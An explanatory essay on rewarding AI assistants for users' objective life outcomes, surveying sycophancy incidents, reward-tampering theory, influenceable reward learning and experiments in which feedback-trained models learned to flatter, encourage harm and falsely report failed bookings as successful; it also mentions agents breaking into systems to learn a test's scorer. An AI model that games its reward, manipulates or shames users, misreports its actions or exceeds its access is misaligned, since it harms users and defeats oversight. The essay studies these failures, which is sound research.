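# Objective life outcomes as wellbeing rewards for AI assistants

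## What a wellbeing reward is: ratings, records and sensor readings

A wellbeing reward is a score that developers train an AI assistant to raise, in the hope that it reflects how well users' lives are going. AI assistants answer people in ordinary language and increasingly act on their behalf, drafting letters, booking appointments and planning their week. Most now run on large language models, which developers train by adjusting billions of internal numbers in response to examples and scores. People consult assistants about marriages and illnesses as well as spreadsheets, and some researchers want developers to train them so that users' lives go better as a result.

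Developers can base a wellbeing reward on users' opinions or on facts from outside the conversation, such as hours slept or whether the user has a job. The argument for outside facts is that an assistant can change a user's opinion far more easily than it can change a payroll record. How much protection this gives depends on who records the facts and whether they are good proxies for wellbeing.

### How a reward shapes an assistant

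Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous and uneven scrape of the internet, then tune it on a smaller set of good examples. Next they steer it with people's judgements, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and adjust the assistant to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that this works well when a rater can judge success on the spot, for instance by checking whether code runs. A rater cannot judge on the spot whether advice about a divorce was successful.

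Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job and open a café. One answer points out that her savings cover four months' rent, and another congratulates her on her courage. If users give the second answer a thumbs-up slightly more often, training makes answers like it slightly more common. Repeated over many conversations, this can produce flattery that nobody intended. As a simplification, the rating is R = B + M, where B depends on how the answer benefits the user and M on how it affects her opinion of the answer. Because training uses only R, and praise is easier to produce than good advice, much of the increase in R may come from M.

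*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes this gap more formally by comparing a doctor's problem with a chatbot's. The doctor chooses a treatment T based on what she knows about the patient, X, and the patient then enters a later state, X′. The chatbot's developer looks for a rule that produces an answer A to a question Q so as to maximise the expected value of S(A, Q), the user's utility from the answer. S(A, Q) does not include X′, so a system can score very well on it without making the patient any better off. The user may not even be the patient, and the best-scoring answer about a treatment can depend on whether a clinician or an insurance agent is asking.

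On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, and that the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Experiments on training with user feedback have produced similar behaviour.

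### Opinions, facts and reported facts

A subjective rating is a person's own judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a mood score or an answer to "How satisfied are you with your life?" An objective indicator is a fact about someone's life that others could establish without asking how she feels about it, such as whether she has a job. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study mostly by researchers at Google, makes much the same distinction between questionnaires and indicators such as education, household income and spending.

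Both kinds of measure are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for wellbeing, which no instrument measures directly. Gaming a proxy means raising it without improving what it stands for. Gabriel and colleagues use the term construct validity for how closely a proxy relates to the unobservable thing behind it, and they note that easy measures often have low construct validity. Money, for example, is easy to count, but having more of it often doesn't make people more satisfied with their lives.

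A user's report that she slept seven hours falls between a rating and a record. It is a factual claim that can be false, but the developer learns it from her, and she may round up, misremember, or want to please an assistant that has encouraged her. Who records the number matters more than what it describes when the aim is to make a measure hard to influence. A verified outcome is an objective indicator that a sensor, an official record or a third party confirms, so it doesn't rest on the user's word alone.

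A feeling can also be estimated without asking the person about it at the time. Slingshot AI, a company whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support, collected 4,976 scores on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question form about symptoms of depression, before people's first conversation with Ash. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that estimates the severity of depression from conversation, built and tested using the forms and early chats of 3,953 of those people. The estimate is not yet a reward, but if a developer rewarded an assistant for lowering it, the assistant could earn the reward by steering people off painful subjects.

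### Four routes of influence

There are four ways to raise a measure of wellbeing with no benefit to the person.

- Sway the person's report. A user has slept badly all week. Her assistant tells her every morning how well she is coping, and on Sunday she rates the week eight out of ten.
- Alter the record. An assistant that keeps a user's to-do list ticks off "ring the landlord" when it has only drafted a message to him.
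- Choose who or what gets measured. A fitness assistant talks a beginner out of "run five kilometres by June" and into "go for a walk on Saturdays", and its goal-completion rate goes up.
- Push the person towards the indicator at the cost of her good. A job-seeker hears every day that any work is better than none, takes night shifts two hours from home, and joins the official count of the employed.

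Rewarding an assistant based on employment records almost entirely removes its incentive to flatter, since nobody asks the job-seeker how she feels. Tax office records are also harder to tamper with than a to-do list. But even when every entry is true, the records don't show how working night shifts affects her.

Gabriel and colleagues add that people adapt to the systems they use, so a metric can gradually stop measuring what its designers intended while still looking good. They cite an experiment that compared a search system with deliberately degraded versions of itself. People succeeded in their searches just as often with the degraded versions because they had learned to work around the faults, so the success rate alone did not reveal the damage.

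### Five candidate indicators

Health, employment, relationships, sleep and goals reached are the obvious candidates for a reward based on life outcomes. They differ considerably in how they are measured. The times below are approximate.

| Indicator | How people measure it | Who holds the data | How long a change takes to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blood pressure, weight, blood tests, diagnoses, hospital admissions | Clinics, insurers, public health services, makers of home devices | Weeks to months for readings; years for most diseases |
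| Employment | Payroll, tax and benefit records; the person's own account | Employers, tax and benefit offices | Weeks to months to find work, plus the delay in official filing |
| Relationships | Counts of calls, messages and meetings; marriage and divorce registers; questionnaires on loneliness or closeness | Phone and messaging companies, registries, the person | Days for contact counts; months or years for a friendship or marriage |
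| Sleep | Wristbands that infer sleep from movement and pulse; laboratory recording; sleep diaries | Device makers, the user's phone, sleep clinics | The next morning; some weeks for a change of habit |
| Goal attainment | A score against a target fixed in advance; app logs; a coach's or examiner's verdict | The user, the app, sometimes a third party | Days to years, depending on the goal |

Sleep gives the quickest feedback of the five but covers the smallest part of a person's life. The device also measures it indirectly, so a person lying still with a book can count as asleep. Employment has the most reliable records, but they don't distinguish a good job from a miserable one. Relationships have poor records, since a quarrel by text message raises the contact count as much as a reconciliation does. Users write their own goals, often with the assistant's help, so the target itself can be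 negotiated.

The column on who holds the data usually gets too little attention. An assistant with permission to operate someone's phone can write to the calendar and the to-do list, and perhaps to the health app, but ordinarily not to a payroll system. Once the assistant keeps the to-do list, the record of completed goals is no longer independent of it, even if that record looked independent when the assistant could only chat.

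Different groups of people also value the same observable thing differently. Gabriel and colleagues give spending as an example, and conclude that a single index could work well for some users but fail or even harm others.

### Who proposes rewarding outcomes

Anderson and colleagues make the most direct proposal. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary mode can stay as it is for coding and summaries. Their running example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and raters who judge one answer at a time will not penalise it.

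Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build a longer-sighted reward, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The first scores each reply for behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. Researchers would still have to check those behaviours against outcomes that matter. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, which gives a score at every step instead of one at the end. They say this helps identify which reply deserves the credit but doesn't settle what counts as a good outcome. The third compares whole histories and favours those that end in less regret or greater clarity over those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner".

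The proposal is to measure wellbeing through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. These would at first be used only to evaluate the system, and then to train it where researchers have validated them. The suggested instruments are the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on aspects of flourishing such as meaning and relationships, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The proposal also allows outcomes specific to the decision in question, which could come from records. Mostly, though, it still relies on users' own reports, collected at a later time.

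The delay does help. The glow of a compliment may fade within a week, and a bad decision has had time to show itself. But the assistant has the same week in which to go on talking, and a user who has heard many times that leaving her job was brave may quite sincerely report no regret. Swaying the report is still possible; it just takes longer. (Anderson and colleagues also face objections about noise and privacy, and the charge of paternalism, which they answer mainly with consent and the user's right to overrule the assistant.)

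In the wellbeing chapter of their study, Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should not harm wellbeing, but they take no position on whether assistants should aim to raise it across the board. They expect that an assistant optimised for wellbeing may need both subjective answers and more objective data, such as income and health, collected from phones, wearables, other sensors and the conversation itself. Because any one proxy may mislead, they suggest starting with many, revising them with public participation, and not fitting the assistant too tightly to any of them. They also worry that most measures of wellbeing rest on correlations, which may not be causal. Even if happy people tend to sleep longer, an assistant that gets people to bed an hour earlier may not make them happier.

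In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo argue that people care about how their lives go over decades, but developers cannot wait decades for feedback. Training therefore has to use what they call validated short-term proxies, such as the quality of intimate relationships. A measurement taken early to predict a later outcome is called a surrogate. Lehman and Ngo also say they do not want measures to be direct optimisation targets, which is hard to reconcile with training on proxies. Developers can partly resolve this conflict by holding some outcomes back as audit measures, which they use to check a system after training and never use as rewards.

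### What developers say they train on

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company already rewards an assistant for its users' later health, work, sleep or relationships, because developers publish little about their reward signals. No developer is known to have said in 2026 that it does this, but that is far from proof that nobody does. The closest statements are about finished tasks, return visits or behaviour inside the chat.

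OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that it also watches whether they return. This describes how it judges the product, and may or may not carry over into training. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* comes closer to verified outcomes. It advises measuring results "in the system where the work happens", but those results are resolved customer complaints and code that passes its tests. Anthropic published a study of how people ask its assistant Claude for personal guidance, which Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The classifier assessed only what Claude wrote and had no information about what happened to the relationships.

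Slingshot AI comes closest to training on what users do later. In its July 2025 launch announcement on Business Wire, the company promised learning from "both immediate and longer-term signals". Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe these signals in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to make 39 predictions at each point in a conversation, including whether the user will agree, complain, voice an insight, or come back within one, three or seven days. The company scored candidate replies by a weighted sum of 26 of these predictions, then trained its assistant, Ash, to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The sum leaves out symptom change on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues write that it "is not measurable at this scale", because the forms are a burden and the people who stop answering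 differ from those who continue. They defend return visits as a precondition for clinical benefit, and cite company data showing that heavier users improved more. But people who feel helped may stay longer, so the association is weak evidence that heavier use causes improvement.

Before any release, Zhu and colleagues tested other weightings on simulated users. A score that rewarded only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the full sum's gain in predicted return visits. It also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in signs of distress to users disclosing less. A reward based on estimated depression would encourage the same steering away from painful subjects.

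They then gave the trained version to about 6,700 real users for three weeks, while a similar number used the old one. The share who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more positive emotion and slightly more insight, while expressions of distress did not change significantly. A server logs each return, so returns are as well verified as any fact in the table above, but they measure use of the app. The trial reported no symptom scores, and it doesn't show whether the people who came back were better off.

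## Formal theory: what makes a reward hard to influence

The server log that counts return visits to Ash is accurate, but the assistant could still raise the count by drawing people back for reasons that do them no good. Accurate records protect a reward only against false entries. Theorists have studied the wider problem of when an AI system gains by influencing its own reward, mostly using the standard model of reinforcement learning. In that model, an agent's actions change the state of the world, and a reward process turns the state into a number that training pushes up. The reward process consists of a scoring rule, a source of information for the rule, and often people who revise the rule. An assistant's actions can influence all of these, as well as the user.

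### Paths from an action to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, and this holds however capable the agent becomes. A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a goal, because an arrow marks a possible effect and the actual effect may be zero.

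Suppose developers reward an assistant for hours slept, as a wristband measures them. At least three paths lead to the reward:

- message → user goes to bed earlier → hours slept → wristband reading → reward
- message → user wears the wristband while lying still with a book → wristband reading → reward
- edit to the sleep app → recorded hours → reward

Only the path through an earlier bedtime affects sleep itself. Everitt and colleagues call the other kind of influence tampering, and distinguish tampering with the scoring rule from tampering with its input. In their toy example, an agent on a grid earns points for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses points for pushing in rocks. In one version, the agent can step on a tile that flips the value of rocks, and the best policy for a standard agent is to make rocks valuable and then collect everything. In another, it can add fake diamonds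 to its own camera view. They also imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination.

One remedy for tampering with the scoring rule is to have the agent evaluate its plans by the current rule, so that it gains nothing by changing the future rule. To address tampering with the input, the reward can depend on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world instead of the raw reading. An agent that has faked a diamond still has the information that the diamond is fake. This second remedy works only if the scoring rule can interpret the agent's estimate correctly. In a large language model, that would mean determining from its internal numbers whether it "thinks" the user slept.

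The same analysis also bears on who should see the data. If the agent and the scoring rule share one source, an agent that corrupts it also loses information it needs. This deterrent disappears when they use separate sources. A sleep coach that plans tomorrow's advice from wristband readings has some reason to keep them accurate. An assistant has no such reason to keep a payroll record accurate if the record goes only to the developer, so the record's protection depends entirely on the assistant having no access to it.

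Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Their definition of tampering deliberately excludes ordinary gaming, and they say that specifying a good reward remains an open problem. So the analysis deals well with an assistant that alters records, but it doesn't address one that bullies a user into going to bed at nine. The bullying affects the reward through the path the designer intended, in which a message changes the user's bedtime and the bedtime is then measured accurately.

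### Who settles what counts as success

An assistant sometimes has to learn its reward function while being trained on it. For example, a user may tell her assistant over several weeks what she is aiming for, and the assistant is then rewarded for helping her get there. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that such a learning process should have.

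A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Individual answers may vary, but the agent can't tilt the average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover and cannot change. Formally, for a history h of actions and observations and possible environments μ,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

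In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions affect only its evidence about which environment it is in, and learning the reward works like ordinary updating on evidence. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

The running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses her career by choosing whom to ask. She will ask her mother even if doing so lowers the reward by one point under both careers, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. If each parent's answer is an independent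 coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent she asks, but her choice of parent still determines her career whenever the two disagree.

A chess example shows why an unriggable reward process may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

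Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid where the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope occupied different squares and every step reduced the score by 0.1. In one setting, both parents would have said "doctor". The standard agent learned never to ask them. Without an answer, its reward function weighted banker and doctor equally, so it went straight to the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Its true score, under the reward function it would have learned by asking, was −0.1. An agent built to be uninfluenceable collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

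An assistant rewarded for the goals its user reaches could have the same incentive. If asking a user what she really wants is likely to produce a harder goal, training would favour not asking, or asking after a bad week, when she'll settle for less. The assistant would then be influencing its reward by choosing what gets measured, without lying or falsifying a record.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to show how a reward can be made uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If the instruction refers to whatever someone will write there in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. The agent also can't influence the reward that people would have written if they had never switched it on. For a wellbeing reward, the first case corresponds to goals that the user wrote down before her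 first conversation with the assistant. The last corresponds to an estimate of what she would have wanted without the assistant, which developers might base on similar people who don't use it.

Both versions are rigid, but people sometimes need to change their goals, as when a woman who planned a marathon breaks her leg. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An indicator fixed in advance, such as blood pressure for a patient who needs it lowered, avoids this problem because the assistant can't influence whether lower blood pressure counts as success, although it can still influence how the pressure comes down.

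### When the assistant changes the person who judges

A further difficulty with letting the user revise her goals is that an assistant may have changed her by the time she does so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the world.

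In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than months of encouragement. Alice would end up content with her diet, though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

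Rewarding an assistant for how the user feels at each moment means maximising the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt, the version of the user who scores the step, changes from step to step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially score the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted he scores each further dose at +100, so the total is positive by the third step. They prove more generally that, with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period if the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it.

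This complicates the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to judge assistants over weeks instead of single replies, because a longer period makes it worthwhile for an assistant to slowly change the user's outlook. Short periods also cause failures. Clickbait earns reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will choose it, while one that optimizes further ahead may not.

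Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. Each either allows influence that most people would object to or is too cautious to be of much use.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier views, so any influence that pleases her at the end is acceptable |
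| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her old preferences and leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her views develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits little except doing nothing |
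| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still require influencing her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the assistant could bring about | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. A reminder to take a prescribed pill might well pass, but persuading Alice to stop worrying about her diet would fail because her earlier self objects. Carroll and colleagues remark that if no policy passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system.

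A reward on an objective indicator most resembles the privileged reward in this table. The standard stays fixed while the user changes, so the assistant gains nothing from altering her judgement as such, but it can still gain from changing her in ways that raise the indicator. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and from then on he rates his life at −10 per step. Similarly, an assistant rewarded when the user has a job could score just as well if she disliked every day of the work.

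### Scoring answers and scoring consequences

The case for outcomes starts from the earlier formula R = B + M. Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, a self-published note that nobody has peer-reviewed, calls the two parts welfare and persuasion bias. With W for welfare in place of B, the rating of an answer a is

R(a) = W(a) + M(a).

Suppose an honest answer has welfare W = 0.6 and bias M = 0, and a flattering one has W = 0.5 and M = 0.2. Their ratings, W + M, are 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the flattering answer. In general, the worse answer gets the higher rating whenever its advantage in M is larger than its disadvantage in W. If M were the same for every answer, the ratings would be inflated but would still rank the answers correctly.

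Now suppose that the user acts on the answer and a program gives the outcome o a score g(o), with nobody rating the answer itself. The reward is the average of g(o) over the outcomes the answer might lead to. The wording of the answer matters only if it changes the probabilities of those outcomes. Flattery that doesn't change them adds nothing to the reward, so M drops out. If g(o) also equals the user's welfare on average, which Gupta calls calibration, the reward ranks answers by W alone.

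*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made the central point earlier, in terms of foresight and hindsight. For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that a particular set has it. If she rates the chat straight away, she is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that prediction. If she rates it after learning what the set can do, the false claim no longer helps the chatbot's rating. The paper's method uses a language model to simulate the outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating, which produced more truthful assistants in the paper's experiments. The method still uses a person's rating, but the person is rating an outcome that has already happened, at least in the simulation.

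They also calculate how far ahead the evaluator needs to look. If r is the reward at each step, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees N steps, then the error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 per week and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most about 3.1 after ten weeks and 0.04 after a year, on a scale where the total can reach 10. The bound requires only that each step's reward has a minimum and a maximum and that later steps count for less. It accounts for how much of the outcome the evaluator sees, but not for how the assistant influenced the user's behaviour along the way.

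### Pressure instead of flattery

Gupta writes that a persuasive but unhelpful answer leads to the same outcomes as a blunt unhelpful one, and treats this as equivalent to calibration. These are separate assumptions. The first is that persuasion doesn't change the outcome, and the second is that the score for an outcome matches the user's welfare. The television example satisfies the first because sales talk can't change how many pixels the set has. Weight loss doesn't satisfy it, because the outcome depends on what the user eats and how much she moves, and an assistant that can only talk can affect these only by persuading her.

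An assistant rewarded for weight loss might therefore learn to shame or frighten people. It could tell a woman every evening that her children are embarrassed by her, or send her negatively framed health messages about early death whenever she logs a dessert. Suppose she then skips meals and loses six kilograms. The scale is accurate, the assistant has altered no record, and she hasn't misreported anything. The reward is now

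S(a) = W(a) + C(a),

where C is what the answer adds to the indicator beyond what it adds to her welfare. Say that a patient eating plan has welfare 0.6 and scores 0.5, and the shaming has welfare 0.3 and scores 0.7. Then C is −0.1 for the plan and 0.4 for the shaming. The shaming is ahead by 0.5 in C and behind by 0.3 in W, so training prefers it. The algebra is the same as for flattery. The incentive to manipulate remains, and it now aims at her conduct instead of her report.

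Liang and colleagues' condition for good feedback doesn't prevent this. It requires that a user's state of mind after the conversation affect the predicted outcome only through what she goes on to do, and fear affects the outcome by changing what she does.

Outcome rewards also lack a protection that ratings happen to provide. People dislike being shamed and would give the assistant a thumbs-down for it, so a reward based on ratings would discourage shaming. A developer who replaces ratings with users' body weight removes the incentive to flatter but also the penalty for cruelty. Adding the ratings back would restore some of that penalty, along with some of the incentive to flatter.

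There is still a reason to prefer outcomes in many cases. An assistant can earn a five-star rating without benefiting the user, but an accurate scale shows a loss of six kilograms only if the user has lost them, which may well be good for her. So C may usually be smaller than M. How often pressure beats support is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how long the developer keeps measuring, since a frightened person may diet for a month and regain the weight by summer.

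### How few users it takes

Training can favor manipulation even when only some users are susceptible to it. Gupta derives, in a few lines, a formula for the share of susceptible users above which this happens.

Let W* be the welfare of an honest response, and suppose the score reports it correctly for all users. A manipulative response has a lower welfare, W′, for ordinary users, and the score reports that correctly too. For a fraction e of users, the manipulative response gets an inflated score G regardless of what it does to them. Its average score is (1 − e)W′ + eG. It beats the honest response when

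(1 − e)W′ + eG > W*, which rearranges to e(G − W′) > W* − W′,

and so when e is greater than (W* − W′) / (G − W′).

If W* = 0.60 and G = 1, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.41, or 2.4%, when W′ = 0.59, and 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, when W′ = 0.30. Gupta offers the formula to explain an experiment with simulated users in which training produced manipulation when only about 2% of users were vulnerable, and says that the size of the inflated score is what matters. The two examples suggest that W′ matters too, since G is at its maximum in both. The threshold falls to a few per cent only when the manipulation is nearly as good as the honest response for everybody else. Subtle manipulation is therefore the most likely to survive training, while responses that plainly harm most users need a large susceptible group.

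With ratings, the susceptible users are people who give high marks when flattered, while with an objective indicator they are people whose number can go up without their being better off. These may be different groups, and the second could be larger. Many people see through flattery, but almost anyone can lose weight by skipping meals or get a job by accepting a bad one. Switching from ratings to objective indicators could therefore raise e, even as it makes each entry harder to fake. Gupta does not estimate e for any real indicator.

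Developers can lower G by capping the score. If the sleep reward stops growing after eight hours, or the weight reward stops growing at a rate of loss that a doctor would approve, the manipulation can add less to the reward. If a cap lowers G to 0.70 and W′ stays at 0.59, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 9%.

Personalisation removes the threshold. If the assistant can tell from the conversation who is susceptible, it can manipulate only those users and give everyone else the honest response. The average score is then (1 − e)W* + eG, which is higher than W* for any e above zero. With 1% of users susceptible, it is 0.604 rather than 0.600. Gupta's defence tests every response on a fresh, representative panel of simulated users, whichever user the response was meant for. This isn't possible with real outcomes, because a developer can only measure outcomes for the person who received the response.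 Randomly assigning people to two versions of the assistant doesn't solve the problem either, because the version that targets susceptible users does have the higher average.

Gupta also proposes a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. In the 2.4% example, suppose 2.5% of users are susceptible and the rest have identical scores. Discarding 3% at each end removes every inflated score, and the honest response scores higher, 0.60 to 0.59. But with those percentages, the general proof guarantees the right ranking only if the honest response improves welfare by at least about 0.17 more than the other response, plus an allowance for sampling error. Trimming also discards the scores of the people the assistant helped most. And as Gupta acknowledges, no amount of trimming helps if the score is biased for the majority, which happens when the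 indicator leaves out something most users care about.

### What the indicator leaves out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares choosing a reward for an AI system to the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can observe only imperfectly. It cites a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whose multitask model describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

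In the simplest version, a worker divides her effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂, and how tired she gets depends only on the total. If the employer pays a bonus b for each unit of t₁, she earns b for each unit of effort she moves from t₂ to t₁, without getting more tired. So any positive bonus reduces t₂ to zero. If she would willingly do some work for a flat wage, and the job is worthless without some t₂, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

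Assistants don't tire or draw wages, so the comparison with employees is loose. The scarce resource is more likely to be the user's time and attention. In a twenty-minute conversation, time spent on the user's step count can raise the reward, while time spent on her sister's illness can't. Whatever an assistant already does well because of the text it learned from or earlier human feedback corresponds to the work an employee would do for a flat wage. A strong reward on steps could crowd it out. The model suggests that the reward should be weak whenever the unmeasured part is essential, which a developer could achieve by giving outcomes a small weight next to other training signals.

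Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more pessimistic result for AI systems. A person's utility depends on L attributes of the world, but the system's reward covers only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources. Under conditions they specify, optimising any fixed reward of this kind eventually leaves the person worse off by any given amount, whatever the starting point.

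A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A user divides ten spare hours a week between extra sleep, x, and time with friends, y, and her utility is ln x + ln y. She starts with one hour of extra sleep and nine with friends, which gives a utility of 2.20. An assistant rewarded only for sleep shifts her hours towards sleep, and its reward rises throughout. Her utility rises to 3.22 at five hours of each, then falls back to 2.20 at nine hours of sleep and one with friends. At 9.9 and 0.1 it is about −0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as her time with friends approaches zero. A developer who checked on her early, while her utility was still rising, would have concluded that the sleep reward was working.

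A logarithm penalises shortfalls more harshly than real life does. The result also depends on goods competing, but some support each other, as when a rested person is better company. Developers don't push training to its mathematical limit either, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists several works that suggest limiting optimisation on purpose to avoid this sort of harm. In the example, an assistant that stopped at five hours would have done only good, though no one could work out when to stop from the sleep data alone.

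*Consequences of Misaligned AI* also describes a solution in which the person keeps updating the reward as circumstances change. Once friends become scarce, she adds them to the list. But Armstrong and colleagues expect this kind of revision during use to be riggable, and after six months with a sleep coach she may not think she is missing friends. The updates are safer if they draw on evidence the assistant has had little chance to influence, such as audit measures or the lives of similar people who don't use it.

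## Experiments: assistants trained or judged on users' approval

The theory predicts that training on ratings will favour flattery. To test this, some researchers trained small language models on approval and observed the resulting behaviour. Others gave assistants to people and compared what they thought at the time with how they said they were doing later. Very little of this work measured anything outside the conversation, such as body weight or blood sugar, though a 2025 trial of a diabetes prevention app did.

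### Training on a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Another language model played users who talked to it and rated some conversations thumbs-up and others thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses individual ratings like these instead of comparisons between two answers, and companies can collect such ratings from the public for free.

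The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful she wants to do, such as theft or drug use | Encouraged it, sometimes with tips on how to go about it |
| Booking assistance | News that the booking worked; she can't see that the booking tool returned an error | Claimed success, carried on as if nothing had failed, or questioned whether she should travel |
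| Action advice | The conversation after she has decided whether to do something risky, which she rates higher if she did it and enjoyed it | Left out the drawbacks, so that many more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its action advice, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A model's answers vary a little at random, and training strengthens the variants that users liked, so tricks can emerge even though the method has no special way of finding them. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same way.

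An outside record would have helped with the false bookings, because a developer could have checked with the airline and rewarded only tickets that existed. But if the score were the share of attempted bookings that go through, an assistant whose booking tool keeps failing could protect its score by discouraging the user before attempting anything, for example by asking whether she really wants to visit New York in this weather.

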